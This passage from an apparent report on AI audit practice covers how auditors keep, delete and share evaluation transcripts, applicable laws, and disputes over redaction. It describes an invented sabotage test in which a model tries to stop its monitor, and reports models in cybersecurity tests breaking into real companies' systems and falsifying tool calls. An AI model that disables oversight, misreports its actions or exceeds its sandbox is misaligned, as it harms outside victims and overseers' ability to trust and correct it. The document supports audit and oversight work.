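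Some developers won't let raw transcripts leave their premises. In that case, the auditor can complete the file on site, seal it with a root hash, and take away the hash and as much of the index as the developer allows. Financial auditing has a comparable arrangement for work done by a second firm. The firm that signs the report must keep the second firm's records or have access to them, and before issuing the report it must obtain that firm's list of significant findings and anything that contradicts the conclusions. An AI auditor needs similar terms in writing, including the right to return and open the sealed file and, ideally, a copy held by a third party.

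### How much documentation is enough

All this takes time that small auditors may not have. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, so a day spent on the file would have taken up a quarter of its testing time. The FRC warns in its 2025 guidance that over-documentation can divert effort from work that would do more for audit quality. An analyst could also fill in every field of the index without asking whether the test measures sabotage, which would be the kind of "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues fear frontier AI auditing could become.

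The usual reply is that auditors can document more important findings in more detail. Under AS 1215, how much to document depends on the risk of error, the amount of judgement involved and the importance of the evidence. The FRC accepts less documentation of an AI research tool if people have checked all its output against the original sources. In the sabotage test, the 4.0% figure needs a full entry because readers will repeat it and the judge model could easily be wrong. A passing remark that the model often boasted about its speed needs only a few run numbers.

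This reply is mostly right, but it assumes that auditors know early on which findings will be important. METR discovered the falsified tool calls by following up an earlier search for deception that had missed them. If it had kept thorough records only of what looked important at the time, it might have had little to follow up. Saving prompts, outputs and settings with software takes almost no staff time, so the auditor should save all of them. Explanations take much longer because people have to write them, and only the findings that reach the report need them.

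That answers most of the objection about time. The objection about judgement is harder, because a form can't make people think. But the fields for disagreements and contrary evidence are difficult to fill in without thinking, so a reviewer would do well to read them first. If both are empty after 1,000 runs of an agent test, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked for disagreements or contrary evidence.

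## How long to keep the records

Auditors may need to keep an audit file for more than a few months after closing it, even though developers replace their models quickly. In the summer of 2026, several companies learned of serious incidents in tests that had finished months earlier.

### Attacks found in old transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own past cybersecurity runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a secret hidden on another machine. They had been instructed that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,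 which had built the test environments.

At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. The company might never have found out without the transcripts.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set it had missed in its first search. That set contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

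Common deletion rules would have destroyed some of this evidence. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 180 days, the January run would have been gone by 30 July at the latest. A 90-day limit would have removed everything from before 24 April by the time the search began, and the earliest of the first three incidents dates from April. Keeping only a random tenth of the transcripts would have left a 53% chance of losing all six runs.

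Anthropic also used the transcripts to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not have run these experiments if it had kept only a summary written in July.

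### What Irregular traced to one scenario

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one faulty scenario, in which a model is asked to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the fictional company's name and didn't notice that it matched a real but little-known web domain. The environment had internet access, and in a handful of runs the model attacked the real site. OpenAI, which heard from Irregular on 29 July, describes the same coincidence.

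Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, which places each of the first three incidents in a different scenario. Irregular does say it is focusing mainly on the incident with the matching name. Most likely, this scenario explains that incident and the other customers' disclosures, while Anthropic's remaining incidents share only the unintended internet access. A list of every affected run, with its scenario and network settings, would settle the question, but Irregular hasn't published one. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total count of incidents, and quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who saw "a lot of marketing spin" in its report.

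Irregular reports that incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. An auditor who kept only a few example transcripts, or only the opening of each transcript, would almost certainly have no record of an incident.

### The right to ask about past runs

The commentary in SC Media proposes a contract right for situations like this. If an evaluator discovers a serious fault in its test infrastructure, a client could ask it to check and report which of the client's past runs used the faulty configuration. The evaluator would also have to notify affected clients of the fault, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. The notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, the evidence examined and the evidence still missing.

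The right could work like this for the sabotage test. Six months after the report, the harness's supplier finds that version 3.2 sometimes dropped the last line of the instructions, the one about the monitor. The auditor asks which runs used version 3.2 and learns that runs 601 to 1,000 did, including 25 of the 40 marked "sabotage". The auditor can immediately report a rate of 15 in 600, or 2.5%, for the unaffected runs, then read the other 400 transcripts to see which runs had lost the line. If the versions had not been recorded, all 1,000 runs would be in doubt. With the versions but no transcripts, the auditor would have to throw out 400 runs, many of which were probably sound.

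Under the proposal, the evaluator decides whether a fault is serious enough to report, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the fault isn't. A contract can reduce this problem by listing faults that the evaluator must always report, such as unintended internet access, missing instructions and disabled safeguards. The commentary also doesn't specify how long the right lasts, and the right is of little use once the logs have expired. The contract should require the evaluator to keep the run records and transcripts for as long as the client can exercise the right.

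An auditor may be on either side of such a contract. An auditor that rents its test environments needs this right from its supplier, and should offer the same right to the developer and to anyone else who relies on the report.

### What the law requires

Five texts matter most for frontier developers in Europe and the United States. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* reproduces its main section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires yearly audits from 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a federal bill introduced on 23 July 2026 and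 sent to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

| Text | Who must keep or publish what | For how long or by when | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer keeps documentation, including descriptions of its tests and results | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Outside testing, with exceptions |
| EU code | Developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Generally before the model goes on the market; more samples on request | As above |
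| California SB 53 | Developer keeps whatever it redacts from published documents | 5 years | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer keeps whatever it redacts from published documents | 5 years | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer keeps the full audit report | While a frontier model is in deployment, plus 5 years | Yearly from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | Within 30 days of receiving it | As above |
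| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Developer keeps the full audit report | While any of its frontier models is in deployment, plus 5 years | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Developer and licensed verifier keep each report and the materials supporting it | At least 5 years after the assessment | Report at least every 6 months |

New York dropped a much stronger record-keeping duty before its law took effect. As first passed, the RAISE Act required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They had to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the original version also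 required a yearly independent audit. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that contains neither duty.

New York's amended RAISE Act is close to California's law, with identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* reports that California deliberately left out mandatory audits. The five-year retention rule in both states covers only material that a developer has cut from a published document, so it doesn't cover a transcript that never appeared in any document.

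Illinois requires an audit and requires the developer to keep the auditor's report, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to keep the records behind it. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy, keep or remove material, so the auditor could leave with nothing but the report.

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and such standards normally require auditors to keep working papers, so a lawyer could argue that the law implies a duty to keep them. But no such standard exists yet for frontier AI, and the argument conflicts with the developer's express power to forbid copies. The drafters did expect working papers to exist, since the law exempts any that reach the state from public records requests.

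Of the five texts, only the FRONTIER Act would expressly require an auditor to keep supporting materials. This duty would cover "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and the licensed organisations that assess them. An official could order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and could ask to see the supporting materials.

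The bill doesn't define "materials supporting the report", however, so an auditor might keep only the 40 transcripts marked "sabotage". Breaking the record-keeping rule also isn't among the offences for which the bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could still seek a court order, and a verifier that broke the rule could lose its licence. For the yearly audits of smaller developers, the bill repeats the Illinois restrictions on copying and requires only that the developer keep the report.

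The bill would also override the state laws if Congress passes it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

Of the texts that already apply, the EU code comes closest to asking for raw evidence, but five samples are very few. Five random transcripts from the sabotage test would miss all 40 cases about 80% of the time. The code partly makes up for this by asking developers to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to supply more random samples if the AI Office requests them. A developer that deleted its transcripts after writing the report couldn't supply more samples, so the code gives developers a good reason to keep the full set.

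### Seven years in financial auditing

Auditors of companies listed in the United States must keep the audit file for seven years from the day they allow the client to use their report. Under international standards, the period is ordinarily at least five years from the date of the report. These periods are similar to those in the AI laws, but they apply to different people and different records. In Illinois, for example, the developer keeps a finished report about itself, whereas a financial auditor must keep its own working papers.

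AI auditors should copy the financial rule on who keeps what, but it makes more sense to count the years from the model's retirement, as Illinois does for reports. A company's accounts for 2026 describe a year that is over, while a finding about a model remains relevant for as long as people use the model, which could be much less or much more than seven years.

The Illinois wording has a gap, though, because a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party for purposes other than research, development or testing. Many of the riskiest models are never deployed in that sense. An internal research model powered most of the agents that METR investigated at OpenAI, and another carried out one of the attacks that Anthropic found. The retention period for such models should run from the last day the developer used them for anything, and the contract should require the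 developer to tell the auditor when it stops using them.

### Reasons to delete

Keeping all records forever is risky. Transcripts can contain personal data, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't allow anyone to keep such data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Using invented test data avoids this problem unless a test goes wrong and exposes real data. The transcripts of the Opus 4.7 attack were valuable evidence, but they could also contain a real company's data and working passwords.

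Some transcripts are dangerous to keep. A test of biological capabilities may record advice that would help someone make a weapon, and a cybersecurity test may record a working attack. The attack loses most of its usefulness once everyone has installed a fix for the flaw it exploits, but the biological advice stays dangerous for longer because human biology can't be fixed in the same way. An auditor should therefore set separate review dates for the two kinds of material.

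Theft is a danger for ordinary transcripts too, because they contain the test, and later models may train on it if thieves publish it. Every extra year of storage adds to this risk, and so does every extra copy, including the second copy that protects the records from loss. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen per year, two copies kept for seven years have about a 13% chance of at least one theft.

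Developers also want to protect secrets, such as hidden instructions, chains of thought and details of unreleased models. Most of these lose value as newer models come out. A developer may also want a transcript deleted because it is embarrassing, and an auditor can't always tell whether the motive is secrecy or embarrassment. The auditor should ask for the reason in writing and offer to seal the transcript instead of deleting it.

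In most cases the auditor can remove the danger without destroying the evidence. Analysts can work from copies with passwords and names removed, while the originals stay encrypted and offline. Giving each transcript its own encryption key also makes deletion easier. If the auditor has to delete run 640, destroying its key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The auditor can keep the run's hash, so reviewers can still check the other 999 transcripts against the published root.

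### When the auditor has the only copy

Under a non-logging guarantee, the developer promises not to keep the auditor's questions or the model's replies. Some AI companies offer business customers a similar promise called "zero data retention". Auditors want the guarantee so that private tests don't end up in training data.

An auditor that loses part of a transcript can normally ask the developer for its copy. Under a non-logging guarantee, there may be no other copy, so it is even more important that the harness saves and copies each reply as soon as it arrives.

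The guarantee also removes a check on the auditor, because a reviewer can no longer compare the auditor's transcripts with the developer's. The contract can preserve much of that check by letting the developer keep the time, length and hash of each request and reply. The developer can't read the test from these records, but it can hash any transcript the auditor later presents and check whether the text matches what passed through its servers. It can also use the number of requests to check whether the auditor left out any runs.

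A developer that keeps no logs of an audit can't search them after an incident. If Anthropic had kept no transcripts of the tests in Irregular's environments, it would have had to rely on Irregular to find the attacks. An auditor that asks a developer to guarantee it won't log the tests should therefore agree to keep the transcripts for a set period, search them when the developer reports a possible incident, and warn anyone the model has harmed.

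Auditors should also read the exceptions in a provider's data-retention terms. Providers often reserve the right to keep requests that their systems flag as misuse, and a test of whether a model will help build a weapon looks a lot like misuse. The auditor should get a written exemption for the test account or assume that the developer may have kept some of the questions.

### What storage costs

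Cost is rarely a good reason to delete transcripts. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, many of them millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged 5 million tokens, at about 4 bytes of text per token:

1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 bytes = 26,000,000,000 bytes, or 26 GB

The records, about 26 gigabytes, would fit on a cheap memory stick. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte per month, cloud storage would cost $1.30 a month, which over ten years comes to $156 for one copy or $468 for three.

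Saving every request in full can make the logs many times larger, because an agent's harness usually resends the earlier conversation with each request. If each run made 1,000 requests averaging 100,000 tokens, the full requests would take up 520 GB. Storing each message once and recording which requests included it would reduce the total to about 26 GB.

Copies of whole servers take up far more space than text. If an auditor saved a 20 GB image of the server after each of the 1,000 sabotage runs, the images would take up 20 TB and cost $1,000 a month to store. All the runs began from the same image, so the auditor can keep one copy of it and, for each run, only the files that changed.

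Choosing what to delete can cost more than keeping everything. The 1,300 transcripts contain 6.5 billion tokens. Having an AI model read them once, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, would cost $6,500, more than 40 times the price of storing one copy for ten years. The larger expense in keeping records is staff time to control access, look after encryption keys and make sure old files still open.

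### A schedule for the sabotage test

An auditor with no stricter legal duty could start from the following schedule. The standard period ends five years after the developer stops using the model or seven years after the date of the report, whichever is later. If the developer has signed the EU code, the auditor could raise the seven-year minimum to ten years to match how long the developer keeps its own documentation.

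| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report, index of findings, list of runs, hashes and deletion records | Permanently | They are small and show what once existed |
| All 1,000 transcripts, server logs, settings, scores and judge's replies | Standard period | A reviewer may need any of them |
| Failed, excluded and debugging runs | Standard period | They show what the auditor left out |
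| Harness, scorer code and starting server image | Standard period | Old logs may be unreadable without them |
| Analysts' prompts and AI-written notes | Standard period | They show how the auditor reached each finding |
| Dangerous material | Standard period, encrypted and offline, with a yearly review | The danger may outweigh the value of the evidence |
| Real people's data and working passwords | Remove from working copies at once; delete from originals when no longer needed to warn victims or investigate | Keeping them puts other people at risk |

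The yearly review of dangerous material should involve someone outside the audit team, who has less reason to want awkward records gone.

Any of these events should stop the clock for the records involved:

- Someone disputes the finding, and the auditor has not yet answered.
- The auditor or a supplier discovers a fault in the harness, the judge model or the test environment.
- The model, or a close relative of it, causes a serious incident.
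- A regulator or another auditor is still relying on the finding.
- A legal hold applies.

When the retention period restarts, it should run for at least another year, since finding one fault often leads people to look for others. Automatic deletion makes these extensions easy to miss, so the storage system should require a named person to confirm that no extension applies before it deletes anything.

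### Recording each deletion

An auditor who deletes a record should write down enough for a reviewer to tell planned deletion from loss or concealment. In this invented example, the auditor finds real customers' addresses in run 640, one of the two runs in which the server rejected the model's attempts to stop the monitor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deleted | Original transcript of run 640, in all three copies |
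| Hash | Hash of the deleted file, which stays in the tree |
| Reason | Someone had left a file of real customers' addresses on the test server |
| Rule applied | Schedule, row on real people's data |
| Checks beforehand | No dispute, known fault, incident, outside reliance or legal hold |
| Approved by | Audit lead and one person outside the team, with dates |
| Carried out by | Storage administrator, with the date and written confirmation from the holder of the outside copy |
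| What remains | Transcript with the addresses removed, the server's log, the judge's reply and the second reader's note |
| Effect on findings | The 4.0% figure does not change. A reviewer can no longer check the edited transcript of this rejected attempt against the sealed original |

The last field takes the most thought. Run 640 was half the evidence for estimating how often the model tried and failed to disable its monitor, so deleting it weakens that estimate even though the headline figure stays the same. The auditor should write this entry before destroying the file, while they can still check its contents.

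When the standard period ends and the auditor deletes the whole archive, the published report also needs a dated note saying that nobody can check the 4.0% figure against the transcripts any more, because people may go on quoting the figure for years.

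## Deciding who may see the evidence

An auditor who has kept all 1,000 transcripts of the sabotage test still has to decide what to disclose, to whom and under what conditions. One option is to let a second auditor read the 40 transcripts marked "sabotage" in a locked room without copying them. Another is to publish the list of scores on a website. Many reasons to refuse one of these don't apply to the other, but people often argue about whether to "release the evidence" as if it were a single decision.

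In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises auditors to be as open as possible by default and to vary the detail for three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Auditors could still share much of the information it would withhold from the public with at least one of the other two audiences.

### What each recipient needs

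The developer has to see enough to fix the model and to dispute mistakes in the audit. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. It doesn't give them the solutions or scoring information for its private tests, and it reports only overall statistics, so that nobody can identify particular tasks and optimise a model for them. But a developer with only an overall score can't show that an answer key is wrong, and Kirgis and colleagues found wrong answer keys in τ-Bench Airline. An auditor who follows SecureBio's rule needs someone other than the developer to check the key.

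A second auditor needs the most material, including the excluded and debugging runs, because their job is to find what the first auditor missed. But that auditor may later work for a rival developer. Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers and auditors were discussing a rule to stop anyone stationed at one AI company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets but would also shrink the already small group of people who can check each other's work.

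A regulator may be able to inspect the developer's systems as well as the auditor's file. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described a draft EU rule that would specify what the European Commission can demand. As of April, the draft covered the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the infrastructure that hosts it, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. A regulator with all this access could repeat the sabotage test without the developer's help.

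Publishing the evidence lets anyone look for mistakes, including people whom neither the auditor nor the developer would have chosen. It is also the only form of disclosure that nobody can undo. The auditor should therefore decide whether to publish last, after other readers have had a chance to notice anything dangerous.

### Five forms of access

The conditions of access determine how much a recipient can check.

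| Form of access | What a recipient can check in the sabotage test | What a recipient can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Every score, the count of 40, and any new question about the runs | Whether the auditor left runs out of the file |
| Inspection on site | The same, as far as time and tools allow | Questions that come up after leaving |
| Random sample | Roughly how often the scores are wrong | Rare events |
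| Paraphrase | Whether the events described would support the finding | Whether the description is fair |
| Statistics only | The arithmetic and the margin of error | Whether any run was scored correctly |

On-site inspection can be almost as good as having a full copy of the evidence, or much worse, depending on the rules. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An escort can stop a visitor from copying secrets, but can also see which transcripts the visitor opens and so learn what the visitor suspects. An auditor should ask for time alone with the records, permission to use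 their own software, and a right to return.

A random sample works well for common errors. Suppose a second auditor reads all 40 transcripts marked "sabotage" and agrees with every mark, then reads 100 of the 960 marked clean and finds no missed sabotage. The second auditor can be 95% confident that the clean set contains no more than about 26 missed cases, which puts the total at no more than about 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%. Reading 300 clean transcripts and again finding no sabotage lowers the limit to seven missed cases, or 4.7% in total. These limits hold only if the second auditor draws the sample after the first auditor has sealed the full set.

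A paraphrase can change the meaning of the evidence, and a reader without the original can't tell. In run 212, the model noted that the job would fit if the monitor were off. Paraphrasing this as "the model planned to stop the monitor" turns an observation into an intention. It helps if the auditor marks every paraphrase and gives the original wording to at least one outside person.

Readers who see only the statistics can still judge how much chance may have affected a result. The Canadian institute wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. If 40 of 1,000 runs are labelled as sabotage, the interval is about 3.0% to 5.4%. That interval doesn't account for labelling errors, so it would be the same even if the judge model had mistaken 15 memory failures for sabotage.

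For the sabotage test, a reasonable starting point would be to give the second auditor a full copy of the evidence and offer the regulator one on request. The developer could inspect the runs it disputes. The public would get the report, the statistics, the index of findings and a few transcripts chosen at random.

### Testing the reasons for withholding

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists acceptable reasons to redact a report: critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The signatories also want every redaction process to have a time limit. An auditor can test any redaction request against this list by asking what harm disclosure would do, which recipients could cause it, and how long the risk would last.

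**Dangerous content.** SecureBio withholds biological material that appears in an existing reference set, the BioTIER refusal set. It also withholds material after consulting people from universities, civil society and government. A rule like this is useful because it relies on judgements from outside the audit. It also justifies removing only the dangerous passage. The score, the settings and the number of runs are rarely dangerous. The Canadian institute would have auditors describe how they created and validated a dangerous dataset instead of disclosing it, and perhaps add made-up examples. Readers would then know what kind of test it was but couldn't check the answers, so the auditor should also find a vetted specialist who can.

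**Live vulnerabilities.** A description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so it should go to whoever can repair it and almost nobody else. The Canadian institute likewise suggests securely sending methods for defeating a model's safeguards to the developer or government institutes. Somebody has to confirm the repair before the secrecy ends. After the summer review, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood noted that they had not verified this. The redaction log should give a date for checking the repair, after which the developer has to justify any further secrecy.

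**Private test questions.** The Canadian institute thinks auditors have to withhold a large proportion of a test's questions to keep later models from training on it, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training data. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it doesn't share with outsiders, and regularly checks whether models do worse on it than on the rest. It also puts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that reveal a leak, into its tests.

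How much of a test one transcript reveals depends on how many different tasks the test has. If a test has 200 different tasks, showing the developer one disputed run reveals 0.5% of them. The sabotage test repeats one task 1,000 times, so the transcript of run 212 reveals the whole test. The auditor should write a second version of the task before the audit and keep it private. The developer can then see run 212, and the auditor can use the private version to test the next model.

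**Personal data.** Names and addresses seldom affect a finding about a model, so removing them takes little away from the evidence. The auditor should replace each name with its own label, such as "Customer A", used throughout, rather than black it out, because a reader may need to know that the model emailed the same person twice.

Developers cite trade secrets to restrict access to a wide range of material, including chains of thought, which rivals could use to train their own models. This is the hardest reason to test because the developer usually knows much more than the auditor about what is secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

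In a November 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could report its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

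Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his two reasons, which are that the details are commercially sensitive and that they could show others how to go faster. The second is a good reason not to publish the details online, but a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator or a second auditor who doesn't build models. Even if Anthropic was right to make every redaction, the redactions could still have left METR's estimate without an outside check.

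Auditors can often redact only the sensitive detail and leave the rest. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI objected to part of one agent's name, so METR replaced that part with "[big]", and readers can still follow the agent throughout the account. Auditors can also replace a secret number with a range.

Nobody lists embarrassment as a valid reason to withhold evidence, and SecureBio gives developers no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. But an embarrassing passage may also contain a real secret, so the auditor can't reject a request to withhold it just because the developer would benefit.

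### Who controls the report

These questions became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when several companies promised embedded evaluation. Embedded auditors work inside the developer, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. They can see far more raw evidence than outside testers, so the developer has more reason to worry about what they publish.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". The open letter appeared on 18 September and had more than 200 signatories by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories wanted embedded auditors to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff and direct contact with company boards. They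 also asked for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and for the right to release evidence as well as findings.

Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with an independent auditor. Trump has called it "morally binding". But it is one page long and, as Reuters points out, doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so an auditor can't use it to settle who may see a transcript or make cuts to a report.

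Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the contract talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what the auditors could publish, because the companies feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some auditors appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract under which an auditor can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

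Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said auditors it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new auditors. Anthropic had already named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new auditor, it could approve Faculty's first report, even though Amodei had promised not to interfere with reports of this kind.

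OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let auditors disclose whether it made major redactions. How much this differs from approval depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers anything the auditor learned inside the company, the developer can remove any sentence that draws on that information. The definition therefore deserves more attention from an auditor than the clause that promises independence.

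The agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are more specific. The company offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce, however, won't be able to publish results about internal-only models.

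Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The last two are reasons for not showing Apollo the records, but technical infeasibility is a claim that OpenAI can't supply them. Apollo should ask for evidence of that claim, such as an estimate of the work involved.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after OpenAI's chief executive publicly promised them employee-like access. The three may have a grievance against the company, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and the published terms support their point about access.

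### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1, the standard from the same forum that published the open letter, is the closest auditors have to shared contract terms. SecureBio, which helped write it, lists key examples from it under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. In them, SecureBio commits to disclosing its tests, settings, results and period of access, and to saying whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. None of the examples covers how long to keep transcripts or who may read them, so an auditor who adopts AEF-1 should write separate contract terms for keeping, copying and sharing raw records.

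Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the 19-page standard ignores long-established rules on independence in medicine and science. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not whether they left such a job last month or are about to accept one. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer on the checklist was "No" even though one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

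Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the auditor but doesn't expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

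These are real gaps in the checklist, though the standard is somewhat stronger than the checklist suggests. Bak-Coleman quotes a passage that requires auditors to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and talks about a job surely qualify. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures page, so the general rule seems to have worked in that case. But a less careful auditor could answer every question on the checklist truthfully and reveal nothing.

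A harder problem is that auditors hope developers will invite them back, which Bak-Coleman argues AEF-1 can't address. METR admitted that a related worry influenced its Hugging Face report. The less an auditor can show the public, the stronger the case for having the original evidence read by a second person who has no hope of future work from the developer.

### Two redaction arrangements at one company

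METR and Redwood published two pieces of work on OpenAI in 2026 under very different rules.

| | Hugging Face investigation, published 26 August | Monitoring review, published 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI received | Private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought | Internal report of 61 pages |
| What the public received | Long report with at most 30 such extracts | Broad summary |
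| What OpenAI could redact | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Sensitive information |
| What the auditors could disclose about redactions | Whether important material was missing | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |

OpenAI could remove almost anything from the August report that wasn't already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts of chain of thought, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased other extracts and put them in curly braces, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. It also marked many cuts where they occurred. For example, it noted in the text that OpenAI had removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model behind most of the attack.

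A statement on the report's first page made these powers tolerable. The statement was that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each cut. If they had failed to agree on an important one, METR could have used the statement to reveal that something important was missing, though not what it was.

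The statement covers only what METR considered important to its own conclusions, and a reader with a different question might care about other cuts. For instance, the missing context about training might help explain why the agents behaved as they did, a question outside the agreed scope. The statement also can't cover records METR never saw.

In October, the auditors had no such right. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. If the summary doesn't mention redactions, readers can't tell whether OpenAI cut anything or how important it was. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

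Some of the difference is reasonable. A review of a company's defences will contain more that could help an attacker than a history of an attack that is over. That justifies a shorter public report but not silence about the cuts, since a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings that affect our conclusions" wouldn't help an attacker. The two jobs also overlapped, so the October terms aren't necessarily a newer policy. An auditor negotiating with OpenAI can reasonably ask for the August terms, which the company has already accepted once.

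### Settling a contested redaction

The auditor and the developer should agree on a procedure before the audit starts, when neither knows which findings will be embarrassing. It could have five steps.

1. **Log it.** The auditor records every cut the developer asks for, including requests that it later drops. Twenty dropped requests that all concern one finding would interest a reviewer.
2. **Give the ground.** A named person at the developer states which accepted reason applies, what harm would follow from publication, and when the reason will expire.
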